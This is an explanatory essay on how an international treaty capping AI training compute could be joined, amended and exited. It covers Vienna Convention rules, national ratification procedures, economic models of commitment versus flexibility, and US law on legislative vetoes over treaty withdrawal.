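# Legislative Lock-in and Fast Revision in an International AI Agreement

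## How states join, change and leave a treaty

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Since 2023, several researchers and campaign groups have proposed treaties that would limit the development of advanced AI. A state considering joining one would want assurance that the others will stay in, which is a reason to make exit hard, for instance by requiring a vote of the legislature. It would also want the terms to keep up with a technology that changes within months, which is a reason to let governments, or a body they set up, revise the terms quickly. A legal device that serves one of these aims can easily hinder the other.

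Suppose two governments agree that nobody on their territory may train an AI model with more than 10²⁵ computational operations. A year later, better algorithms let a developer use 10²⁵ operations to train a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ when the governments signed. Nobody has broken the treaty, yet the same limit now allows far more capable models than either government meant to allow. Who may lower the limit? If the two governments cannot agree on a new one, may either withdraw, with or without its legislature's approval?

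The case is hypothetical because the United States and China have no binding agreement limiting frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. By September 2026, however, worry about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for their leaders' next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

### What a compute cap measures

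Training a model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations, which adjust the model's internal settings. A compute threshold is a limit or trigger set at a given number of these operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The total can be calculated from the hardware and the training time. For example, ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days.

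Governments care about what a model can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023 and finds that most of them still rely on compute. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Compute also comes from physical chips, which few companies make and which inspectors can count. Critics respond that scaling laws are observed patterns that may not continue. But the alternatives are harder to use, because there is no standard measure of training data quality and a model's capabilities are hard to predict before training. The usual compromise is to use a compute threshold as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer inspection.

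Proposals differ widely on where to set the compute threshold. Those in the review by Scholefield and colleagues range from 10²¹ FLOP (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil) to 10²⁵ (the campaign group PauseAI), a factor of ten thousand. Existing rules set thresholds at or above the top of that range. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models above 10²⁵, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶. Some proposals have tiers. Tolga Bilge's draft would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models above 10²³ and would ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ entirely.

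Any initial cap will become outdated. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that even a cap below the level in common use would not pause AI development, because better algorithms and data would keep improving the models. Miotti and Wasil therefore propose that the parties meet at least once a year to review the cap. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who have written on thresholds in domestic regulation, think revision might be necessary every couple of months.

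Other terms besides the number would also need definitions. Experts disagree on whether the count should cover only the main training run or also later tuning and the compute the model uses in operation. The drafters would have to decide when a modified copy becomes a new model. If the agreement covers hardware, they must specify which chips count and how many a site may hold before inspectors have the right to visit, and these rules could become outdated as chip designs change. Because advances in algorithms weaken the cap, an agreement might also restrict some research on them, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2025 draft does. The drafters would then have to distinguish forbidden research from ordinary computer science, and that definition would probably be the hardest to write in a way that never needs revision.

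### Joining

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains rules on making, changing and ending treaties. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties* records that the United Kingdom ratified it in 1971 and China joined in 1997, while the United States signed in 1970 but never ratified. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) reports that US courts and the executive branch still generally regard the Convention as a statement of customary international law, the rules that bind states through their general practice. It also notes that a witness told a Senate committee in 2016 that the Senate does not share this view on some important points. Many of the Convention's rules are defaults, so drafters of an AI agreement could write their own provisions on amendment and exit, and the Convention would fill any gaps.

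A state normally joins a treaty by signing it and later ratifying it. To ratify, the state formally declares to the other states that it consents to be bound, usually by depositing a document with whoever keeps the treaty. Signature alone does not usually oblige a state to carry out the terms. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, however, a state that has signed subject to ratification must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. A government that signed the cap and then rushed to complete a giant training run before ratifying would struggle to show that it had complied with Article 18.

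A treaty enters into force on the date it becomes legally binding on the states that have accepted it. The text normally sets the condition, such as a certain number of ratifications. If it sets none, the treaty enters into force once every state that negotiated it has consented to be bound. Before then, states can agree under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties to apply all or part of the treaty provisionally. A state can end its provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to join.

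A state may also join with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes a provision's effect on that state. It may not do so if the treaty forbids reservations or if the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Reservations are reciprocal, so if one state exempted its military training runs and another accepted this, the second would have the same exemption towards the first. For a treaty meant to stop a race, a ban on reservations looks like the safer choice, but it is likely to meet resistance in the US Senate, whose Foreign Relations Committee has long objected to such bans.

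### Changing the terms

Under Article 39 of the Vienna Convention, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement, and they conclude that agreement in the same way as any other unless the treaty provides otherwise. Neither of the two governments with the outdated cap could therefore change it alone. They would have to negotiate a new figure, express their consent to it and bring it into force, much as they did with the old one.

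When a treaty has more than two parties, Article 40 applies. A state that wants a change must notify all the others, and each may take part in the negotiation. The amendment binds only the states that accept it. If ten states have a training cap of 10²⁵ and seven accept a lower one, the seven owe each other the lower cap, but the old cap still governs their relations with the other three. This is tolerable for tariffs, which a country can set differently for each partner. But a training run is the same size whichever partner is concerned, so in practice seven states would keep to the lower cap while three remained free to train up to the old one. Unless it declared otherwise, a state that joined after the amendment would be a party to the new version and, towards the three, also to the old one.

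Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets some of the parties change a treaty's terms among themselves if the treaty does not forbid it, the other parties keep their rights, and the change does not undermine the treaty's purpose. A few states could probably agree on a stricter cap this way, but an agreement among them to loosen the cap would almost certainly not meet these conditions.

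Drafters commonly work around this slow default by putting a provision in an annex or a protocol. An annex is a part of a treaty, usually technical, that follows the main text. By default, the parties amend it the same way as the rest of the treaty, but the treaty can set an easier procedure for it, such as a council vote or a deadline after which silence counts as acceptance. A protocol is a separate agreement made under an earlier, more general treaty. It lets willing states go further without reopening the parent treaty, but it is not faster in itself, because states usually have to ratify it separately.

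### Leaving

A party may withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent (Article 54 of the Vienna Convention). If the treaty has no provision on withdrawal or termination, no party may leave unless the parties evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right (Article 56). A party leaving on either ground must give at least twelve months' notice. Withdrawal normally covers the whole treaty, so a government that objected to only one annex could not drop it and keep the rest.

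Twelve months is a long time in AI, so Finke proposes a four-month notice period for withdrawal. Finke reasons that a party is most likely to want to leave when a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train at the limit and begins to build a data centre for them. The quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice when construction began could leave by the time it finished. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. The proposal also depends on construction times staying the same.

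A government might try two further grounds in the Convention against the outdated cap, one of which is breach. Under Article 60, if one party to a two-sided treaty violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, the other may suspend or end the treaty. If a treaty has more than two parties, the others can end it over one state's breach only by unanimous agreement, but any innocent party may suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes everyone's position. A secret training run far above the cap would plausibly be such a breach. Algorithmic progress is not a breach, since every developer may have stayed below 10²⁵.

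The remaining ground is a fundamental change of circumstances (Article 62), and its conditions are strict. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations that remain. Better algorithms fail the first condition, because practically everyone who proposes a compute threshold predicts them. They probably do not transform the obligation either, since it is still to stay under the same number. Finke thinks a likelier candidate would be a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking its members. That would be a far graver change, but it would be hard to call unforeseen if the drafters had discussed it. A party relying on Article 62 must also notify the others and, except in special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. A government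 that wants a way out of an obsolete cap should therefore negotiate one at the start.

None of these rules requires a legislature to approve a withdrawal. Under Article 67, a notice of withdrawal signed by a head of state, head of government or foreign minister needs no further proof of authority. A parliament has a role in the decision only if domestic law gives it one.

### What legislatures do

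In the United States, the President's officials negotiate and sign a treaty, and the President then sends it to the Senate. The Foreign Relations Committee has no deadline for reporting it to the full chamber. A treaty on which the committee takes no action stays there from one Congress to the next, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). Senators can attach reservations by simple majority, but final consent takes two-thirds of those present, so 34 senators can block a treaty if all 100 vote. If the Senate consents, the President, rather than the Senate, decides whether to ratify. If the treaty requires new domestic law or money, both houses of Congress must pass the legislation.

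The parties repeat much of this process when they want to change the terms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), US presidents ordinarily send amendments to the Senate too, unless the treaty provides another way of making them. The usual wait for committee consideration is a year or two, according to the same study. Algorithms would have improved again by then, and the new cap might be as loose when it took effect as the old one was when the talks began. The US Constitution has no provision for leaving treaties, and presidents have ended them both with and without the approval of Congress or the Senate.

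Under China's *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* (1990), the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify or abrogate treaties and important agreements. Article 19, in the text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, applies the procedure for concluding a treaty to amending and leaving it too. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that the committee used this power on 6 November 2026 to ratify the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China had proposed. On paper this is a stricter requirement than the American one, but it adds less assurance than the rule suggests because the legislature follows the party leadership. In the EU, the Council, which represents the member governments, concludes treaties, but it first needs the European Parliament's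 consent for the most important kinds. The British government must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, during which the House of Commons can delay ratification by voting against it, but ratification does not require a vote in favour.

Governments can also avoid much of this by using executive agreements, which the executive concludes without submitting them to the legislature as treaties. These agreements are equally binding under international law, and Mulligan cites an estimate that they make up more than 90% of US international agreements.

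### Lock the commitment, or leave it with executives?

Legislative entrenchment means using legislatures to make a commitment hard to leave or change. Its supporters worry first about being left alone in the agreement, since a government that holds back its own developers loses ground if its partner leaves after the next election. Finke assumes, pessimistically, that nobody could force a great power to comply and that it would keep its promise mainly to protect its reputation. If so, a domestic rule is one of the few other ways to hold it to the agreement. An exit veto, which stops the executive from withdrawing without legislative approval, would prevent a new president from undoing the agreement with a letter. The consent of two-thirds of the Senate also usually shows the other side that the agreement has support beyond one party.

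The case for keeping the agreement in executive hands starts with the fact that its threshold will become outdated. Officials with technical staff and intelligence reports could agree on a new figure in weeks. A Senate minority that can block a reckless loosening of the cap can also block an urgent tightening, or keep a restriction in place after the danger has passed, needlessly depriving people of the technology's benefits. Stronger legislative lock-in also may not increase compliance. Finke expects governments to change their minds about the risks and benefits of AI faster than they do in other fields, and argues that a state with too little freedom under the agreement becomes more likely to violate it. The drawback of executive control is that if a president can join the agreement by signature, the next president can often leave it the same way.

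The two camps are partly talking about different clauses. One cares most about the promise to stay in the treaty and the other about the compute limit, and the Vienna Convention does not prevent a treaty from setting different rules for each. But Finke observes that raising the limit far enough amounts to ending the agreement, so officials who can change it freely could dissolve a treaty that no legislature had voted to leave. In the case of the two governments, the treaty loses its effect without anyone deciding to end it, because models trained below the cap keep improving while the cap stays at 10²⁵ and both legislatures keep their vetoes.

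## Why commitment and flexibility conflict: the formal models

A government can sincerely want to keep a promise when it makes it and want to break it a year later, even if its values haven't changed. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency, and Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the standard account of it in 1977. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. But builders foresee that the government will want to protect houses once they exist, so they build anyway.

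Most later work is about inflation. A government promises stable prices, and workers and firms agree wages on that basis. A little unexpected inflation would then make labour cheaper and raise employment. Because workers and firms anticipate this temptation, they agree higher wages in advance, and the country gets higher inflation with no gain in employment.

The two governments with the compute cap are in a similar position. Each signs because it wants the other to hold back. Once the other does, a training run above the cap may offer a bigger lead than it would in an open race, so the temptation to break the cap can grow while the treaty is working. A partner who expects this will concede little at the start. The textbook solution is to take the decision away from the later government, but the resulting rule cannot respond to anything its drafters failed to foresee. Orphanides (1999) studied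 a version of the Kydland-Prescott problem and found that, when discretion brings some benefit of flexibility, adopting a rule is optimal only under certain circumstances.

### Putting a price on breaking the rule

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) looks for a middle course. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but keeps the right to override the banker at a cost c. In simplified notation, the government's loss is

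L = (y − k)² + χπ², plus c if it overrides.

Here y is output relative to its normal level, k is the government's over-ambitious target for y, π is inflation, and χ is the weight the government puts on inflation. Output is y = π − πᵉ + z, where πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they fixed their wages and z is an unforeseen shock. The banker has the same loss function but with a larger weight on inflation, χ + ε. People form their expectations, the shock occurs, the banker chooses inflation, and the government either accepts that choice or overrides it, which adds c to the government's loss.

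After the shock, the government would like inflation of (πᵉ + k − z)/(1 + χ). The banker prefers a muted version, (πᵉ + k − z)/(1 + χ + ε). The government's loss from living with the banker's choice grows with the square of the gap between the two, so overriding is worth the cost when

|πᵉ + k − z| > √(c(1 + χ)) × (1 + χ + ε)/ε.

For shocks within this limit, the banker's rule holds. For larger shocks the government would override the banker, who knows this and therefore adjusts policy just enough to make overriding not worthwhile. The threat of an override thus changes policy even though the government never carries it out. The range of shocks in which the rule holds is centred on πᵉ + k rather than on zero, so a bad shock can fall outside it when an equally large good one would not.

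An intermediate penalty for overriding the central banker can work better than either extreme. With no penalty, the government always gets its way and people expect high inflation. A small penalty lets the banker hold inflation slightly below what the government wants. The harm from responding imperfectly to shocks grows with the square of that small gap, while expected inflation falls roughly in proportion to the gap, so the change is an improvement. If the penalty is so high that no shock would justify an override, lowering it until only the worst shocks would can also help. The benefit in those cases grows with the square of the shock, but expected inflation rises only in proportion to it, so allowing overrides is worthwhile if severe enough shocks are possible.

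For a treaty, c is the harm a government suffers from breaking or leaving it, including lost reputation and domestic political trouble. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, likewise measure the strength of a commitment by how much policymakers lose if they deviate from it, and name that loss as a key reason why policymakers avoid strong commitments. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* applies similar reasoning to agreements between states. In its model, the possibility of exit lowers the optimal level of initial cooperation, but never so far that no state would ever leave.

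An exit veto raises c by different amounts for different presidents. Lohmann's mechanism works because every government faces the same c, so its threat to override is credible only when the shock is large. A veto barely constrains a president whose party controls the legislature, but may be insurmountable for the next president. Unless legislators vote according to the size of the emergency, a president's ability to exit depends on having a majority rather than on the size of the shock.

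### Freedom up to a bound

A treaty can limit which choices are available instead of penalising departures from a rule. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) shows when this is the best arrangement. Its main case is a person who expects to be tempted to overspend, but it also applies the model to fiscal constitutions, which are closer to treaties. Citizens value public services g and private consumption x at θU(g) + W(x), where U and W are ordinary utility functions. The number θ measures how much public services are worth this year, and only the government observes it. The government maximises (θ/β)U(g) + W(x), with β below 1, so it behaves as if services were worth more than they are. Before anyone knows θ, the citizens decide which levels of spending to permit, but they cannot fine or reward the government.

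If outsiders could verify θ, the constitution could prescribe the right spending for each value, and commitment would not conflict with flexibility. Because they cannot, the best arrangement always includes a cap on spending. A biased government facing θ wants to spend what an unbiased one would want to spend facing θ/β. When θ/β exceeds the highest value θ can take, no possible circumstances would justify that spending, so leaving the government free to choose it does no good. The best cap is even lower than this argument requires. It equals the spending that would be right, on average, across all the shocks for which the cap binds.

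Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and the government overvalues services by a quarter (β = 0.8). Under the formula of Amador and colleagues, the cap binds whenever θ exceeds 1, which is half the time. A smaller bias calls for a looser cap, so if the government overvalues services by only 11% (β = 0.9), the cap binds about 27% of the time.

For complete freedom below the cap to be optimal, the model also requires that F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) not fall as θ rises towards the point where the cap binds. Here F(θ) is the probability of a shock no greater than θ, and f(θ) is the density of shocks at θ. Roughly, shocks must not become rare too abruptly as they get larger. Evenly spread shocks meet this condition, and so does almost any distribution if the bias is small. Where the condition fails, the citizens can do better by also banning some intermediate levels of spending.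 Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, later corrected two other results in the article. They showed that the best arrangement can include "money burning", in which the government must waste some resources to get the option it wants. This adds a cost similar to Lohmann's on top of the cap.

In the AI agreement, the compute cap takes the place of spending. Suppose a council of government delegates knows more than any legislature about current algorithms, but leans towards looser limits because its members' companies want to train larger models. In the model, the best rule would be a fixed ceiling, with the council free to choose any cap below it. With a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, the council could lower the cap to 3 × 10²⁴ after an algorithmic advance and later raise it again, but could not raise it to 2 × 10²⁵ without the legislatures. Adding a floor would need some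 further justification, such as a fear that the leading state would push the cap down to stop its rivals from catching up. The drafters should also expect a biased council to choose the ceiling much of the time, as the government in the numerical example does, so they would have to set the ceiling at a level they could accept in an ordinary year.

A ceiling that is right this year will probably be too high next year, because algorithmic progress accumulates. Amador and colleagues extend their result to several periods, but only if each period's shock is independent of the last. Halac and Yared adapt the approach to governments whose shocks persist over time, which is closer to the AI case. Such persistence suggests that a treaty's band must move or expire.

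### Escape clauses and expiry dates

Trade treaties often let a government break a rule temporarily if it accepts a penalty. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) models two countries that set trade barriers in each of many periods. Each country does best when it raises its own barriers and the other keeps its barriers low, but both would rather keep barriers low together than raise them together. The gain from cheating, B, varies with pressure from domestic firms, which neither government can predict.

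Without an escape clause, each government must be patient enough to resist the largest temptation that could ever arise. If P is the average payoff from mutual cooperation, N the payoff when both cheat, and δ the weight a government gives to the next period relative to this one, cooperation requires

δ > Bmax/(P − N + Bmax).

If cooperation is worth 2 points a period more than mutual cheating and the largest temptation to cheat is 8 points, the discount factor δ must exceed 0.8 to sustain cooperation. If the largest temptation were 38 points, δ would have to exceed 0.95.

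With an escape clause, a government may raise its barriers for one period, visibly pay a penalty k, and return to the agreement without retaliation. K is the penalty at which the government would be indifferent between paying and quitting for good. If k is below K, the government complies when B is smaller than k, uses the clause when B is larger, and never quits. If k is above K, nobody uses the clause, and a large enough shock ends the agreement. If k is very low, the agreement survives but governments escape from it constantly. Rosendorff and Milner therefore expect states to negotiate a moderate penalty. A government that wants to be trusted again has a reason to pay, so no court has to collect the penalty, and the treaty's institution need only report whether the government paid.

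Some evidence from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, fits this account. States that used its formal escape clause owed compensation or faced retaliation, and they invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the less burdensome antidumping rules more than two thousand times from 1970 onwards. The comparison is loose, since antidumping rules cover a different kind of complaint. In *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, Bagwell and Staiger (2005) consider governments that can also hide how much pressure they are under, and find that limiting repeated use of an escape clause can make the parties better off.

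Arms control agreements rarely have escape clauses. Rosendorff and Milner note that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and most of the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet strategic weapons, allowed withdrawal or had an end date but did not provide for temporary escape. They suggest this is because leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over arms control, though they do not test the idea. AI firms can lobby as hard as steel producers, so on that reasoning an AI treaty would need an escape clause. But an escape from an AI treaty would be harder to reverse, a difference they do not discuss. A government can lift a tariff and restore roughly the old position, whereas a state that escapes a compute cap for three months keeps the model it trained. The escape would be temporary only if the state also had to delete the model or put it under joint control.

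Another option is to let the whole treaty expire. In Koremenos's *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), states sign an agreement without knowing how it will divide the gains between them. They learn this from experience and can then renegotiate. The more uncertain the division, the more likely they are to want a limited term. Noise makes renegotiation less useful, because if results vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, the parties learn little from a few years of it. A state that fell behind under a compute cap, for example, might not know whether to blame the cap or a shortage of chips.

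*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) derives three predictions: states should choose a finite duration more often when uncertainty is greater, more often when they are more averse to risk, and less often when the cost is higher. A random sample of agreements across the four major issue areas of international relations strongly supported all three. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's later book, reports that the typical agreement in her random sample has a finite duration, as do over 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones. These figures are hard to reconcile with the view that states make promises credible mainly by binding themselves permanently.

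Finite terms may also make the first deal easier. When a bargain will last, each side has more reason to hold out for a better share. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without a finite duration took twice as long to negotiate as finite-duration and other short-term agreements. This is a correlation, and hard subjects could lead to both long talks and permanent treaties. Research on investment treaties separately supports the learning part of the theory. In *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, Haftel and Thompson (2018) argue that states reopen the terms after learning about their legal and political consequences.

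According to *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements*, short-term contracts can be worse than no contract because of hold-up: a country that invests in useful technology now may face heavier demands at the next negotiation, so it invests less. Finke adds that AI developers who expect a cap to lapse could spend its last year preparing to exceed it, and that the expiry date would give lobbyists a target. Finke still recommends a five-year term, with a possible two-year extension if the parties have not agreed on conditions for relaxing the limit.

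The states may also disagree about the term. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to become more powerful gives up an opportunity when it accepts high exit costs. A country that trails in AI but expects to catch up would therefore want something in return for accepting a legislative lock. Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025), in *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, analyse a case in which neither side knows at the start whom the agreement favours and either can leave at any time. With AI, a few months of experience could convince one side that it is losing.

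### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A compute treaty with an up-to-date cap is worth 100 points a year to a state, and nothing after another major party leaves. Under a locked package, legislatures must approve both withdrawal and any change to the cap. The yearly chance of exit is 5%, but an outdated cap reduces the treaty's value to the state by d points a year. Under a free package, executives decide both, so the cap is always current, but the yearly chance of exit is 20%. A constant chance of exit is a simplification, but *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) similarly assumes that a central bank breaks its plans with a fixed probability that the public knows.

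Over five years, if everybody stays for the first, the locked treaty is in force for an average of 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ = 4.52 years. The same sum with 0.8 gives 3.36 years for the free treaty. The free treaty is therefore worth 3.36 × 100 = 336 points, and the locked treaty is worth 4.52 × (100 − d). These are equal when d is about 26, so the state should prefer the locked treaty if the outdated cap reduces the treaty's value by less than that each year, and the free treaty if the reduction is larger.

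| Yearly chance of exit, free | Yearly chance of exit, locked | Average years in force, free | Average years in force, locked | Yearly cost of an outdated cap at which the choice flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 3.36 | 4.52 | 26 points |
| 20% | 15% | 3.36 | 3.71 | 9 points |
| 5% | 2% | 4.52 | 4.80 | 6 points |

The lock is worth much less if the veto barely deters exit, or if the parties were likely to stay anyway. The example also favours the lock by counting every exit as a loss, even though some departures from the rule are justified in Lohmann's model.

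A constant d is unrealistic, because a cap that fits in the first year will fit worse in each later one. Suppose instead that d starts at zero and rises by the same amount every year. If nobody revises the cap for five years, the choice in the first row flips when the yearly rise reaches about 14 points. If the legislatures reset the cap at the start of the third and fifth years, the choice flips only when the yearly rise reaches 64 points. So the speed of revision can matter more than the exact strength of the veto.

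A package that locked withdrawal but left the cap to executives would score 452, higher than either of the others. But as Finke observed, officials can effectively end a treaty by raising its cap far enough. If the chance of this were 16% each year, the mixed package would score no higher than the free one, since 0.95 × 0.84 is about 0.8. A ceiling of the kind Amador and colleagues describe would lower that chance, though it would also sometimes block a justified change.

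### Where AI strains the models

How much discretion a treaty should allow depends partly on who can observe the shock. If all parties can measure algorithmic progress, they can write the response into the treaty and need not trust anyone's judgement. Published methods and benchmark results reveal some of this progress, but a training technique that a company keeps secret is private information that even its government may not have. In the model of Amador and colleagues, the party with discretion also has the private information. A treaty council would have to get it from developers that benefit from a loose cap, so giving the council more discretion would achieve little unless it also had access to the companies' records.

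Slow procedure is a separate problem. In Lohmann's model, the government can override the central banker before the shock does its harm, and in Rosendorff and Milner's, a government can escape in the same period the pressure arises. But if a new training method spreads in three months and the Senate's committee takes its usual year or two, the old cap stays in place for most of the period that matters, even if the legislature would readily approve a new one.

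In the trade and spending models, the emergency and the temptation both push towards loosening the rule. With AI, a discovery that makes small training runs dangerous would call for a lower cap, while commercial pressure would still favour a higher one. An escape clause wouldn't help in that case, because any government may already train less than the treaty allows but needs a joint procedure to make its rivals do the same. This is a reason to let a council lower the cap quickly and to require legislatures to approve any increase above a fixed ceiling.

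That asymmetry works badly for the shock that worries Finke most, in which a state outside the treaty acquires enough chips to catch up with its members. The members might then want a higher cap within months. If the council could only tighten the cap and the legislatures were slow to raise it, a member that felt threatened would have to choose between falling behind, breaking the cap and trying to withdraw.

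## Making withdrawal depend on the legislature

In 2023 the US Congress passed what appears to be its first law forbidding a president to leave a treaty without legislative approval. The law covers the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, which founded NATO. It was Section 1250A of the defence act for 2024 and is now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code. Anyone drafting a similar rule for an AI agreement would probably start from its text. But no president has tested it, and the executive branch has a standing legal opinion that Congress may not restrict withdrawal in this way.

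### From decision to exit

A president who wants to leave NATO in compliance with Section 1250A must consult the foreign affairs committees of both houses, notify them in writing at least 180 days before acting, and obtain either the consent of two-thirds of the senators present or an Act of Congress. The president may send the formal notice of withdrawal only after meeting these requirements. Under Article 13 of the treaty, the notice goes to the US government itself, which informs the other members, and American membership ends a year later. The process takes about eighteen months even if Congress agrees promptly. Until Congress agrees, officials may not spend federal money to support a decision to leave.

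The two forms of approval are not equally hard to get. An Act needs a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate, because a minority there can block it by prolonging debate. A president who wants to leave will sign it. Joining a treaty takes up to 67 Senate votes. A large enough governing party could therefore leave NATO or repeal Section 1250A without the opposition's votes.

The 180-day wait would be the first thing to change for AI. With the four-month notice period that Finke proposed, withdrawal would take ten months even if the legislature voted in the first week. A deadline for the vote, perhaps thirty days after the president's request, would keep the veto without the long delay.

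### The executive branch's objection

The Treaty on Open Skies lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. In 2019, when the Trump administration was considering leaving, Congress required the administration to warn it 120 days before giving the other parties any notice of withdrawal. In May 2020 the administration told Congress it had decided to leave and notified the other parties without waiting the 120 days. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch has historically treated as binding, had advised that the waiting period was unconstitutional.

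The Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) argues that the Constitution makes the president responsible for carrying out treaties and for speaking to other governments. A withdrawal clause gives the United States a right, and the office regarded using that right as part of carrying out the treaty. It relied on *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that only the president can recognise foreign states, partly because the country must speak with one voice. The office also knew of no treaty that had survived because Congress wanted to keep it and the president did not. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since the office also said that Congress had almost never tried to prevent or delay a withdrawal.

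According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), presidents and Congress generally shared the decision to leave a treaty in the nineteenth century. Presidents began leaving treaties on their own in 1899, and this became normal during the twentieth century. Until 2020, however, they had apparently claimed this power only when Congress had not forbidden withdrawal. Supporters of Congress argue that because the Senate has a role in making treaties, leaving them requires similar consent. Supporters of the president reply that presidents can dismiss Senate-confirmed officials without the Senate's consent.

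If the drafters of an AI treaty put the exit veto in the Senate's resolution of consent, a later president could still dispute it, even though the president who ratified the treaty would have accepted it. The Congressional Research Service mentions such conditions as one way for Congress to assert a role. But in 1979, when some senators wanted to approve SALT II, an arms treaty with the Soviet Union, only if the president would need the Senate's approval to end it, the Office of Legal Counsel considered that unconstitutional in any form, whether a reservation, a resolution or a statute.

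### Getting into court

The Supreme Court has had one case about who may end a treaty, and it avoided the question. President Carter ended a 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan as he opened relations with Beijing, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The trial court ruled for them and the appeals court for Carter. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. Four justices considered it a political question, meaning one for the president and Congress to settle. Justice Powell cast the fifth vote for dismissal on preliminary grounds. He thought the case was premature because Congress had taken no formal action against the termination, and wrote that the Court would have had a duty to decide if Congress had done so.

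Section 1250A is the kind of formal action Powell was asking for. The Court has also become more willing to hear such disputes. In 2012, in an earlier ruling in the *Zivotofsky* case, it held that judges can decide whether a statute is constitutional even when the statute touches on diplomacy. A court that heard a dispute over withdrawal would probably apply the test from *Youngstown* (1952), under which a president who defies an Act of Congress can win only if the Constitution gives the power to the president alone. The president won on that ground in 2015, over the power to recognize foreign states. The Congressional Research Service does not predict how a court would rule on treaty withdrawal.

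Lawyers and scholars who met congressional staff in July 2026 were more confident. The Brookings Institution's *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* (2026) reports broad agreement that a president who defied Section 1250A would be in the weakest legal position. Participants also disputed the historical evidence for unilateral withdrawal. One cited research showing that a State Department list of such exits, which supporters of presidential power often cite, consists largely of old naturalisation treaties that presidents had ended in consultation with the Senate's committee. But another participant called litigation a long shot. The group had met to work out what a legal challenge would look like, which may have influenced its view of the merits.

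Whoever sues must also have standing, which in US law requires a concrete injury of their own that a court can remedy. This requirement may be the harder one to meet. Individual legislators usually cannot sue over an injury to Congress as a whole, and courts have dismissed their suits over treaty exits, including one by 31 members over withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A chamber that formally authorised a suit would have a better chance. An early version of Section 1250A set up a process for authorising one, but negotiators removed it because, according to participants in the Brookings Institution session, the whole provision would otherwise have failed.

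The participants discussed other possible plaintiffs. Perhaps fewer than a hundred Americans work directly for NATO in jobs that depend on their country's membership. A university and a city in Virginia appear to hold contracts with a NATO command there. Defence companies also have contracts, but little wish to fight the administration. A bolder theory is that 34 senators could sue together, because that many can block a treaty's approval and an unauthorised exit would nullify their votes. This theory fits poorly with Section 1250A, which also allows exit by an ordinary Act, and 34 senators are too few to vote one down.

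Finding a plaintiff to challenge withdrawal from an AI treaty could be even harder. AI developers would mostly gain from an American exit, and people made less safe by it would share that injury with everyone else. An inspector who lost a job or a company that lost a contract to monitor chips might have standing. Authorising each chamber in advance to sue would be more reliable.

The courts would also have little time. Several participants thought a NATO case would have to take place between the notice and the end of the one-year period, since earlier it might be premature and later it might be too late to preserve membership. An AI agreement with a four-month notice period would leave the courts only those four months. The British case over leaving the EU moved unusually fast and still ran from the summer of 2016 to January 2017. Some participants argued that the notice period does not start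 if the notice is unlawful. That may be right in law, but a company could complete a training run before a court ruled that way.

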